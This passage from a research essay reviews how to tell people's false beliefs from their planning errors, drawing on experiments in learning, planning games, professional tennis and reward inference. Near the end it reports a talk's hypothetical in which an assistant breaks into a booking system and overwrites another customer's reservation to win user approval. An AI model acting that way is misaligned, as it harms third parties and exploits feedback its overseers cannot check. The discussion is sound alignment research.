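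They also seem to have thought they had little left to learn. In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any time and ignore the remaining rounds, although this didn't let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the rates chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of those who didn't know them.

Esponda and colleagues describe the learning with a simple model. If someone starts with belief $p_0$ and then sees $n$ positive tests, of which a fraction $f$ are successes, their new belief is

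$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + \sigma n}\,p_0 + \frac{\sigma n}{\eta + \sigma n}\,f$$

Here $\eta$ is people's confidence in their first answer, measured in observations, and $\sigma$ is the share of the evidence they use. Esponda and colleagues estimated $\eta$ at 4.2 for people who knew the rates and 2.2 for those who didn't. In 200 rounds, people see about 59 positive tests. Someone who knew the rates and started at 64 per cent would finish at about 43 per cent if they used all 59. People in this group finished at 54 per cent, which implies that they learned only as much as three positive tests could teach them. The same calculation gives about six tests for those who didn't know the rates. Esponda and colleagues conclude that excess confidence and inattention contributed about equally to the difference between the groups.

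Base-rate neglect is harder to place in a model of a person. In any one task it is a false belief about what a positive test means. But at the end of the experiment, the researchers gave everyone a new problem with different rates, and this time told both groups the rates. Base-rate neglect was now much more common among people who had not known the earlier rates, even though their beliefs about the earlier projects had been more accurate. They had learned how often those projects succeeded, but not how to use a rate. This is more like the distortion $g$ that Shah described to Filan, which turns any true picture into a false one, than like a fixed false belief. To predict a person's answer to the next problem, a modeller needs to know the rule that produces the belief.

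People who learn from feedback may not learn a rule they can apply elsewhere. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, studied whether people raise their estimates after a positive signal and lower them after a negative one. Most failed to do this at first and improved with feedback, but only half of those who learned to do it still did so when the numbers changed.

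The main experiment also complicates the test of telling people the truth. The two rates were true and were enough to solve the problem, but knowing them made people's later beliefs worse. In a separate voting task, people again learned better without the numbers. When the researchers described the options in a more complicated way, participants became less confident, and those who had the numbers did as well as those who didn't.

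### Turning back at a large loss

An experimenter can isolate planning errors by making the consequences of every move certain and showing people the payoffs. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) did this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, using a game in which players moved between six boxes. Each box led to two others, one for each button, and these never changed. Each move won or lost points. The screen showed the available payoffs and the number of moves in the round, which ranged from two to eight.

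Some moves had a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group, but led to a gain of 140. In one three-move round, the best route that avoided the large loss totalled −20. For the group with a loss of 70, the route through it gained 120 over the next two moves, for a total of 50.

Players tended to stop thinking about a route when they came to a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call *pruning*. If $q$ is the chance that a player stops there and treats everything beyond as worth nothing, the move's apparent value is

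$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-q)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

With $q = 0.6$, the route through the loss seems worth −70 + 0.4 × 120 = −22 on average, slightly worse than −20. A player who always looked ahead to the end would make the same choice if they believed that a large loss had a 60 per cent chance of ending the round.

However, players seem to have known what came next. In short rounds, they were able to take a large loss to reach the bigger gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. A limit on how much people can work out explains why the length of the round mattered, whereas a false belief about the boxes or a simple dislike of losses does not.

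The researchers fitted several models to these choices. A model in which players considered every route to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices. The fit improved when players could stop considering a route at any point, and again when they could stop more often after large losses. In the best model, which predicted 91 per cent of choices, players also learned to favour boxes that had usually led to good results.

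The attraction explains a mistake that no belief about later moves could justify. From one box, players could lose 20 points to reach another box from which they could collect a large gain. They did this 90 per cent of the time when they had enough moves left. On their last move, they could no longer collect the large gain and could have gained 20 points instead, but they still chose to lose 20 about 40 per cent of the time.

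Pruning did no harm in the group with a loss of 140, because an equally good route always avoided that loss, and did the most harm in the group with a loss of 70. If people ignored what lay beyond a loss only when it wasn't worth the effort, as the theory of construals suggests, those with the most to gain from looking further should have pruned less. But allowing the amount of pruning to differ between groups did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that often helps but persists when it doesn't.

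### Five moves ahead

People who have too many routes to consider can prune some of them or look only a few moves ahead. Researchers often study this second strategy with a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board. The players know the rules, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about 12 million billion.

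*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that a model of limited search describes people's moves well, both in the laboratory and online. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a similar model to represent experts, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' work with people who had played for hours. These players' choices fit a search that expands 636positions and reaches about five moves ahead. There are about 45 million possible sequences of five moves from an empty board, so the search has to be very selective. The second paper proposes a much shallower search for people reasoning about games they have never played.

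If practice makes people look further ahead, an error can shrink with experience even if nobody had a false belief about the rules. But this comparison is between different games and players, and the expert model also estimates more accurately than the beginner's how promising a position is. Someone who overrates having three pieces in a row has, in a sense, a false belief about how such games end, although they could correct it by reasoning from rules they already know. So a person can know the rules of a complicated game and still have false beliefs about the consequences of a move.

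### What professionals believe about their serves

In tennis, the server gets two tries to hit the ball into the service box and loses the point by missing both. Winning a service game takes at least four points and a lead of at least two. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used these rules to estimate what professionals believe. They set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and studied the server's choice between serving to the receiver's left, to the right or straight at the body. They focused on ten pairings of six former world number ones, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, using volunteers' records of their hard-court matches.

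The economists estimated the true dynamics from what happened after each serve. They allowed the results to depend on the side of the court, on whether it was a first or second serve, and on whether the server had chosen the same direction last time. If $p$ is the chance that a first serve in some direction lands in, $w$ is the chance of then winning the point, and $V_2$ is the chance of winning with a second serve, the value of that direction is

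$$pw + (1-p)V_2$$

Suppose a tennis player's first serve to the left lands in 60 per cent of the time and wins 75 per cent of points when it does, while his first serve to the body lands in 70 per cent of the time and wins 65 per cent when it does. If he wins half the points on his second serve, serving left first wins 65 per cent of points overall and serving to the body first wins 60.5 per cent. If he uses both equally often and makes few random errors, he must think they are equally good. He may believe that the serve to the left wins only 67.5 per cent of points when it lands in, or that the serve to the body wins 71.4 per cent, and we can't tell which from his choices.

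Anderson and colleagues dealt with this by searching for the beliefs that best explained both the servers' choices and the real results. Including the results keeps the inferred beliefs as close to the truth as the choices allow. Rawat and Rust note that the method also needed limits on the form of those beliefs.

It also needed an assumption about planning, and the economists tried three: that a server maximises his chance of winning with each serve, winning each point, or winning the whole game. They calculated how often the servers would win if they knew the estimated true probabilities and planned in each of these ways. The table shows the percentage of service games won for some of the pairings.

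| Server and receiver | As they served | Best for each serve | Best for each point | Best for the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 | 85.5 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |

These gains are large partly because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55 per cent of points rather than 50 wins 62 per cent of games rather than 50. But planning beyond the current point adds almost nothing, so a short horizon can't be why these players lose games. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main cause is false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to optimise.

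The inferred beliefs depended heavily on how far ahead the servers were assumed to plan. If Nadal planned for the whole game when serving to Federer, his choices would imply that he expected to win 64 per cent of his service games, but he won 79 per cent. For most pairings, assuming this much foresight made the servers look far too pessimistic. Assuming that servers planned for each point fit best in four of the ten pairings, for each serve in three, and for the whole game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the choices that assumed nothing about planning fit best.

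Professionals could easily hold false beliefs of this kind despite years of practice. A player would need about 1,800 first serves in each direction against the same opponent to be reasonably sure that one direction wins 65 per cent of points and another 60.5. The economists had only about 1,000 to 2,400 serves in total for each pairing, so their estimates are uncertain too.

This matters because someone who uses noisy estimates to pick the best of many strategies will tend to pick one that looks better than it is, as Jiang and colleagues showed for planners with little data. Anderson and colleagues checked their strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and the gains remained. But they centred the variations on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategies, so this check can't remove all of the exaggeration. Checking the strategies on matches they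 had not used for the estimates would be a stricter test.

Other economists have reached the opposite conclusion. A tennis server who always chose the best direction would become predictable, so game theory predicts that both players will vary their play until every direction the server uses is equally likely to win the point. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's results fit this prediction very closely.

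Anderson and colleagues think that such studies miss differences between serve directions because they ignore the server's previous choices. When their own analysis left out those choices, they could reject the hypothesis that the directions had equal chances of winning a point in only two of the ten pairings, compared with nine when it included them. But in eight of the ten pairings, they found no significant evidence that previous choices affected the results of serves. Their case for false beliefs therefore relies on effects that are hard to detect in most of their data.

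Even if the directions are unequal, the cause may not be a false belief. The model doesn't include habit or the tendency to fall back on a favourite serve under pressure, so it can only represent both as beliefs about what wins. A player may also deliberately serve in a weaker direction to keep the receiver guessing. The calculations treat the receiver's behaviour as fixed, but opponents would learn to anticipate the calculated best strategies, so Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to adopt them. They also calculated less predictable strategies, which won fewer games than the best ones but still more than the players' own.

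A serve may not go in the direction the player chose. Anderson and colleagues think this doesn't matter much because their categories are broad and their players are good. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, instead estimates how widely serves scatter around their target before calculating where to aim. This separates choosing a poor target from missing a good one.

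### How the task decides which fault appears

Laboratory games with stated rules favour, by design, explaining mistakes as planning errors. Huys and colleagues' players could see the payoffs, so the researchers had good reason to attribute mistakes to planning. The same is true in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, where people trace a path through a fully visible grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some grids, always heading for the nearest gem leads to a dead end, and finding a way through may require planning as many as eight gems ahead. These tasks are good for measuring how people plan, but they can't show how often poor planning causes mistakes outside the laboratory, where nobody shows people the payoffs.

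The tennis study favours the opposite placement. It allows beliefs to vary in many ways but planning in only three, so it will tend to describe any fault outside those three as a false belief. The physics questions favour this placement even more strongly, because participants only make predictions and have nothing to plan.

The tasks also differ in how many later steps matter. In the game with six boxes, players had to add up gains and losses over as many as eight moves, and their errors grew with the length of the round. A tennis server loses almost nothing by ignoring everything after the current point, but has to estimate small differences from noisy results. Planning errors should therefore be most common where a good choice depends on many later steps, and misbeliefs should be most common where the results of each choice are hard to learn. A student writing a thesis faces both difficulties,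 because they have to arrange months of work with little idea how long each part will take.

Esponda and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they varied whether people knew the rates while keeping the projects and the feedback the same. After 200 rounds, people who had known the rates from the start still gave estimates that were 13 percentage points too high, while the estimates of those who had never seen the rates were only 5 points too high. Experimenters who use games with stated rules therefore can't assume that people will draw the right conclusions from those rules.

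## What it costs to choose the wrong placement

Since a modeller often can't tell a false belief from a planning error, it matters how much harm a wrong guess does. Sometimes it does none. The man with the tax return waits equally often if he has a discount factor of 0.5, or if he has one of 0.9 and believes that waiting leaves him a 68 per cent chance of finishing. Suppose he is really impatient, but a modeller blames the false belief. Next year the refund is different, and the modeller has to infer its value to him, $R$, from how often he waits. The first expression below is how much better starting tonight really seems to him, and the second is how much better the modeller thinks it seems:

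$$0.5\,(0.9 - 0.5)(R - 2) - 2 \qquad\qquad 0.9\,(0.9 - 0.678)(R - 2) - 2$$

Both equal $0.2(R-2) - 2$, so the modeller will infer the right value for every refund from the wrong explanation.

The mistake starts to matter when the modeller uses the explanation somewhere else. Suppose the man also has toothache. Seeing the dentist tonight gives him a 90 per cent chance of being free of pain tomorrow, and waiting gives him 50 per cent. Relief is worth 10 to him and an evening off is still worth 2. A low discount factor would affect this choice as well, but a false belief about paperwork would not. Leaving out random errors, a modeller who has put the bias in the wrong place will misjudge how much he wants relief:

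| What is really wrong | What the modeller thinks is wrong | What he does | Inferred value of relief (really 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.5 | False belief about paperwork | Waits | Less than 7.6 |
| False belief about paperwork | Discount factor of 0.5 | Goes tonight | More than 12 |

This assumes that he discounts relief from pain the same way he discounts a refund, but the evidence on whether a person plans the same way in different tasks is mixed.

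The modeller could have forecast every tax return correctly without discovering the mistake. In a more extreme example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time, and a model that includes the goal may do worse if it gets some detail slightly wrong.

### Assuming that there is no bias

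Researchers have mostly measured the effect of leaving the bias out altogether, which is a cruder mistake than misplacing it. Chan and colleagues simulated people with each of the biases in their catalogue and had a program infer what those people wanted. They began with 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The program was scored on the probability it gave to the true reward function, out of 64 possible ones, after observing up to 30 steps.

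A program that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could score worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The tax return shows how this can happen. Suppose a modeller initially thinks the refund is equally likely to be worth 5, 10 or 15 to the man. It is really worth 10, but he has a discount factor of 0.5 and makes no random errors, so he waits every year. The modeller assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, and so expects him to wait 71 per cent of the time if the refund is worth 5, and 29 per cent if it is worth 10. After ten years, the modeller's probability for the true value will have fallen from one in three to about one in 7,400.

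Chan and colleagues found the same kind of damage in a driving simulation. They also illustrate it on a small grid, where a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is further away than they plan ahead. A modeller who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

A program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues also had the program assume a low discount factor when the person had a short horizon, and vice versa, and it again did better than with noisy rationality. But both of these are planning errors that make people neglect the future, so the result doesn't show what happens when a modeller mistakes a planning error for a false belief.

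### When a bias makes behaviour more revealing

A program that knew the bias exactly could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

A modeller can learn more from an impatient man's choice than from a patient man's. Suppose the modeller knows only that the refund is worth either 10 or 15. A man with a discount factor of 0.9 who never errs will start tonight either way, so the modeller learns nothing about the refund from his choice. A man with a discount factor of 0.5 will start only if the refund is worth more than 12, so a modeller who knows about his impatience can tell which refund he expects by whether he starts tonight.

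The driving simulation worked similarly. A car has to merge into traffic, and the program has to infer which of four reward functions its driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever the reward function. One who plans only three or five steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if the reward function gives enough weight to speed. The program's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 per cent for five steps and 25 per cent for seven, which is no better than guessing among the four.

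Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks an irrational person's behaviour can reveal everything about their rewards, while a rational person's reveals nothing. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they warn that irrational behaviour is more informative only if the modeller has a precise model of the bias. A modeller who puts the bias in the wrong place therefore loses this advantage if the mistake changes the model's predictions. Their experiments used only simulated people.

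### Whether a small error can ruin the inference

No model of a person will be exactly right, and even a nearly correct one can lead a modeller to infer rewards that are far from correct, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If a hidden quantity $\theta$ is near 0, the person wants low numbers, and if it is near 1, they want high ones. The modeller assumes the person is noisily rational, which is correct with one exception. When $\theta$ is near 0, the person is also extremely fond of a tiny range of numbers close to 1. The range is so narrow that they hardly ever pick from it, so the model's probabilities are almost perfect. But if the only number the modeller sees comes from that range, the modeller will wrongly infer that $\theta$ is near 1.

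Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any set of observations if the possible actions are continuous. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to occur at exactly the actions the modeller happens to observe.

They then look for a condition that rules it out. Roughly, if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. Most ordinary preferences seem to satisfy this. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues give a small grid that violates the condition, where going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Anca Dragan, who worked on the study, said in a talk that people probably violate the condition, though not by much (Dragan, 2023, in *Optimized Misalignment*).

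When the condition holds, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds and $D$ measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions. To calculate $D$ for one situation, we take the logarithm of the person's real probability of each action divided by the model's probability, and average these using the real probabilities. If the man with the tax return waits 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 29 per cent, $D$ is about 0.20. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

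Hong and colleagues also derive separate limits on $D$ for a false belief and for a wrong discount factor:

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P \qquad\qquad D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the true and believed probabilities for any action. The modeller assumes a discount factor of $\tilde\gamma$, and the person's actual discount factor is $\gamma^*$.

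We can apply both formulas to the man with the tax return, who has two actions and a largest reward of 10. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9 and he believes that waiting leaves him a 68 per cent chance of finishing. His probabilities of finishing and not finishing are each wrong by about 18 points, so $\Delta_P$ is 0.36 and the limit is about 1,400. If instead his beliefs are correct and his discount factor is 0.5 when the modeller assumes 0.9, the limit is 320. The first limit is more than four times the second, although the two biases make him behave identically and the actual $D$ is 0.20 in both cases. A modeller therefore can't use these formulas to tell which kind of bias does more damage. The formulas do show that the damage is at most proportional to the size of the bias, and that the limits get looser as the discount factors approach one.

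Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small in practice by simulating people on a grid who choose between a nearby square worth 1 and a better but more dangerous one further away. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted too steeply. The modeller assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the distant square. With either bias, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. People who underestimate the danger head for the distant square, while those who discount too steeply settle for the near one, so we would expect a modeller who confuses the two biases to correct the inferred reward in the wrong direction.

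Hong and colleagues also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. They then had a modeller infer where the landing pad was, using a blend of a near-optimal player and the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation's share of the blend increased. This is encouraging, but every blend included some of the imitation, so the modeller always had a partly correct model of the players. If a modeller instead attributes crashes to impatience when the players misjudge gravity, refining the account of their impatience may not bring the model any closer to how they play.

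### Why other researchers are less hopeful

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude much more pessimistically that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave their condition on behaviour mostly unexamined.

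Another objection is to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the inferred rewards. They use the squared distance between the true and inferred numbers. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but changes nothing about what the person should do. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but someone who acts on the wrong one will do the opposite of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order.

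The assumption of a single best reward function matters a lot when the discount factor is wrong. Suppose the modeller assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward for entering some situation and subtract 10 for leaving it a step later. At 0.9 these changes cancel out, so the altered rewards predict the same behaviour and the modeller can't rule them out. But at 0.89 they are worth 9 − 8.9 = 0.1 to someone who enters and leaves. If we make both changes a thousand times larger, they still cancel at 0.9 but are worth 100 at 0.89, far more than the man's refund. A tiny error in the discount factor can therefore greatly change which policies look good.

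False beliefs cause the same trouble. A bonus of 1 for finishing the return after waiting and a penalty of 1 for failing cancel out on average if the chance of finishing is 50 per cent. A man who thinks the chance is 68 per cent expects to gain 0.36, and we can again make the bonus and penalty as large as we like.

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to both kinds of mistake. That result requires the inferred rewards to produce exactly the same best policies as the true ones, and the paper notes that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give similar policies. The 2024 paper instead measures the size of the error, but it still counts a model as reliable only if *every* reward function that fits the behaviour is close to the true one. Hong and colleagues consider the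 average error when only one reward function fits.

Which conclusion applies depends on how much the modeller already knows about the person's rewards. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the modeller cannot add huge rewards that cancel out, so the more hopeful result applies better. If the modeller allows any reward function, a slightly wrong discount factor or belief can cause much larger errors.

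### Treating a bias as noise

A modeller who can't decide where a bias belongs could try to avoid the question by treating it as noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this by estimating $\beta$ instead of fixing it in advance. It finds the $\beta$ that best fits how simulated people pursue a known goal, then uses that $\beta$ to infer other goals.

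This improved the inferred rewards of short-sighted people but not those of optimistic ones. The best $\beta$ for short-sighted people was about the same whatever the goal, but it varied more for optimists. That makes sense because an optimist's false beliefs grow with the stakes, so a $\beta$ measured with one goal may be wrong for the next. The comparison covers only one planning error and one source of false beliefs, which is too little evidence to say that noise can generally stand in for planning errors. Even for short-sighted people, a model of their actual bias often did much better.

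Ghosal and colleagues also found that it is safer to overestimate how erratic people are than how rational they are. Suppose the man with the tax return has no bias and the refund is worth 10, but one evening he waits by accident. A modeller who assumes $\beta = 1$ gives this a probability of 29 per cent. One who assumes $\beta = 5$ gives it 1 per cent, and will be much too quick to conclude that he doesn't want the refund. One who assumes $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 48 per cent, and learns very little from it but is not badly misled. Chan and colleagues' program used a model of noisy rationality with $\beta$ fixed at 10, which may explain some of the damage they found. With a lower or fitted $\beta$, the difference might have been smaller.

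In a study of seven people, estimating $\beta$ helped when they had to demonstrate a route with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only had to choose the better of two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

Chan et al., Hong et al. and Ghosal et al. mainly compare a biased person with a model that contains no bias or only noise. They show that ignoring a bias can lead to large errors. But to measure the effect of choosing the wrong placement, researchers would have to fit a false-belief model to people with a planning error, fit a planning-error model to people with a false belief, and then test both on new tasks.

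### What feedback leaves out

The same problem arises when developers train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The usual methods assume that the judges are noisily rational and know how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when the judges' beliefs change but the goal stays the same.

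In one experiment, 211 people helped plan a route for an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable, and the others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants then chose between routes, corrected routes by dragging them, and placed obstacles to make the elf plan again. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

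People who read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The difference was about one standard deviation and did not vary detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for a different kind would not have removed it. A system that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable could wrongly infer that these people prefer longer routes. Shaheen and colleagues cite work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring false beliefs led a program to infer the opposite of what people wanted.

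Participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip. These ratings accounted for a little over half of the difference in feedback when the pictures showed grass, and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may come from beliefs that one question measured badly, or from people doing what they thought the instructions hinted at. The study gives strong evidence that information about the environment changes feedback, but weaker evidence about how much of that change happens because people's beliefs changed.

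Planning errors can also make feedback misleading. In an October 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan described two cases in which a user approves of something they don't want. In one, an assistant finds that a restaurant is full, breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that they have a table and gives a thumbs up. In the other, a person with an addiction would ideally like to be free of it, but when rating answers prefers the ones that feed it.

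The first user has a false belief about what the assistant did and would withdraw the approval if they learned the truth, while the second may know exactly what the assistant is doing. A developer who sees only the two ratings can't tell these cases apart, and showing users more of what the system did would correct only the first. Dragan also said that a system should stay uncertain about what people want, but that this won't protect it from systematically biased feedback. She had become less worried that AI systems wouldn't understand what people want than that they might understand it well and still pursue something else, because developers train them towards the feedback.

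### Choosing a remedy

A helper who has the wrong explanation may offer the wrong help. The table shows how much two kinds of help would be worth to the man with the tax return, judged by what he really wants and assuming he believes the helper.

| Why he waits | Tell him the true chance of finishing | Make him start tonight |
|---|---|---|
| He believes that waiting leaves an 80 per cent chance | Gains 0.88 | Gains 0.88 |
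| He gives tomorrow too little weight | No change | Gains 0.88 |
| An evening off is worth 4 to him | No change | Loses 1.84 |

Overriding his choice works for both mistakes, but it harms him if he isn't making one. With these numbers, the helper should override him only if he is more than 68 per cent likely to be mistaken. Telling him the truth is much safer, because it does no harm if the diagnosis is wrong. His response also helps to test the diagnosis.

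For the impatient man, a deposit that he loses if he doesn't start could replace the override, because he can refuse the deposit if he really prefers the evening off. If he is naive about his impatience, he may first need to hear how often he has put off the work. A reminder is the natural remedy for someone who knows documents may be missing but has left this out of his plan.

Another option is to translate a person's actions, as the Lunar Lander assistance did. This suits people who want the right result but are wrong about how to get it. If a driver turns the wheel too little because she overestimates how sharply the car responds, a program could turn it further for her. But suppose she knows how the car responds and turns too little because she looks only a few metres ahead. When she notices the bend and corrects her steering, the program will exaggerate the correction and may send her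 off the other side of the road.

Çelikok and colleagues simulated assistants for both kinds of bias. One was a driverless car that had to infer how steeply its passenger discounted and how much trouble it was for the passenger to take the wheel. It first took the direct route, which passed a donut shop. If the passenger took over, the car used that evidence and proposed a detour around the shop on later trips. The detour worked only when taking the wheel was moderately troublesome. When it was very easy, the passenger rejected the detour and got the donut anyway. When it was hard enough, the car could drive straight past the shop. Diagnosing the bias correctly was therefore not enough, because the passenger also had to accept the help.

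In their other experiment, a simulated person looked for food on a grid and maintained a shelter. Every move failed 10 per cent of the time, but the person believed that ordinary moves failed 55 per cent of the time and diagonal ones always failed. The assistant worked out these beliefs in about ten steps and did not explain to the person that they were false. It then did better than both the person alone and an assistant that ignored the person's beliefs, because it could choose diagonal moves where the person would accept them.

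In each experiment, the assistant considered only the kind of bias that the person really had. The car did not have to consider whether its passenger was misinformed, nor did the assistant on the grid have to consider whether its partner was impatient. The experiments show that an assistant can find the strength of a bias and work around it, but they don't show that it can tell which kind of bias a person has.

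Even with the right diagnosis, correcting a false belief can take more time than it saves. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The rover can test rocks from a distance, and the assistant knows the rover's sensor is accurate. The person thinks the sensor is poor and wants to drive up to every rock before testing it. The assistant could test each rock from afar repeatedly until the person is convinced, but that might take longer than driving to all of them.
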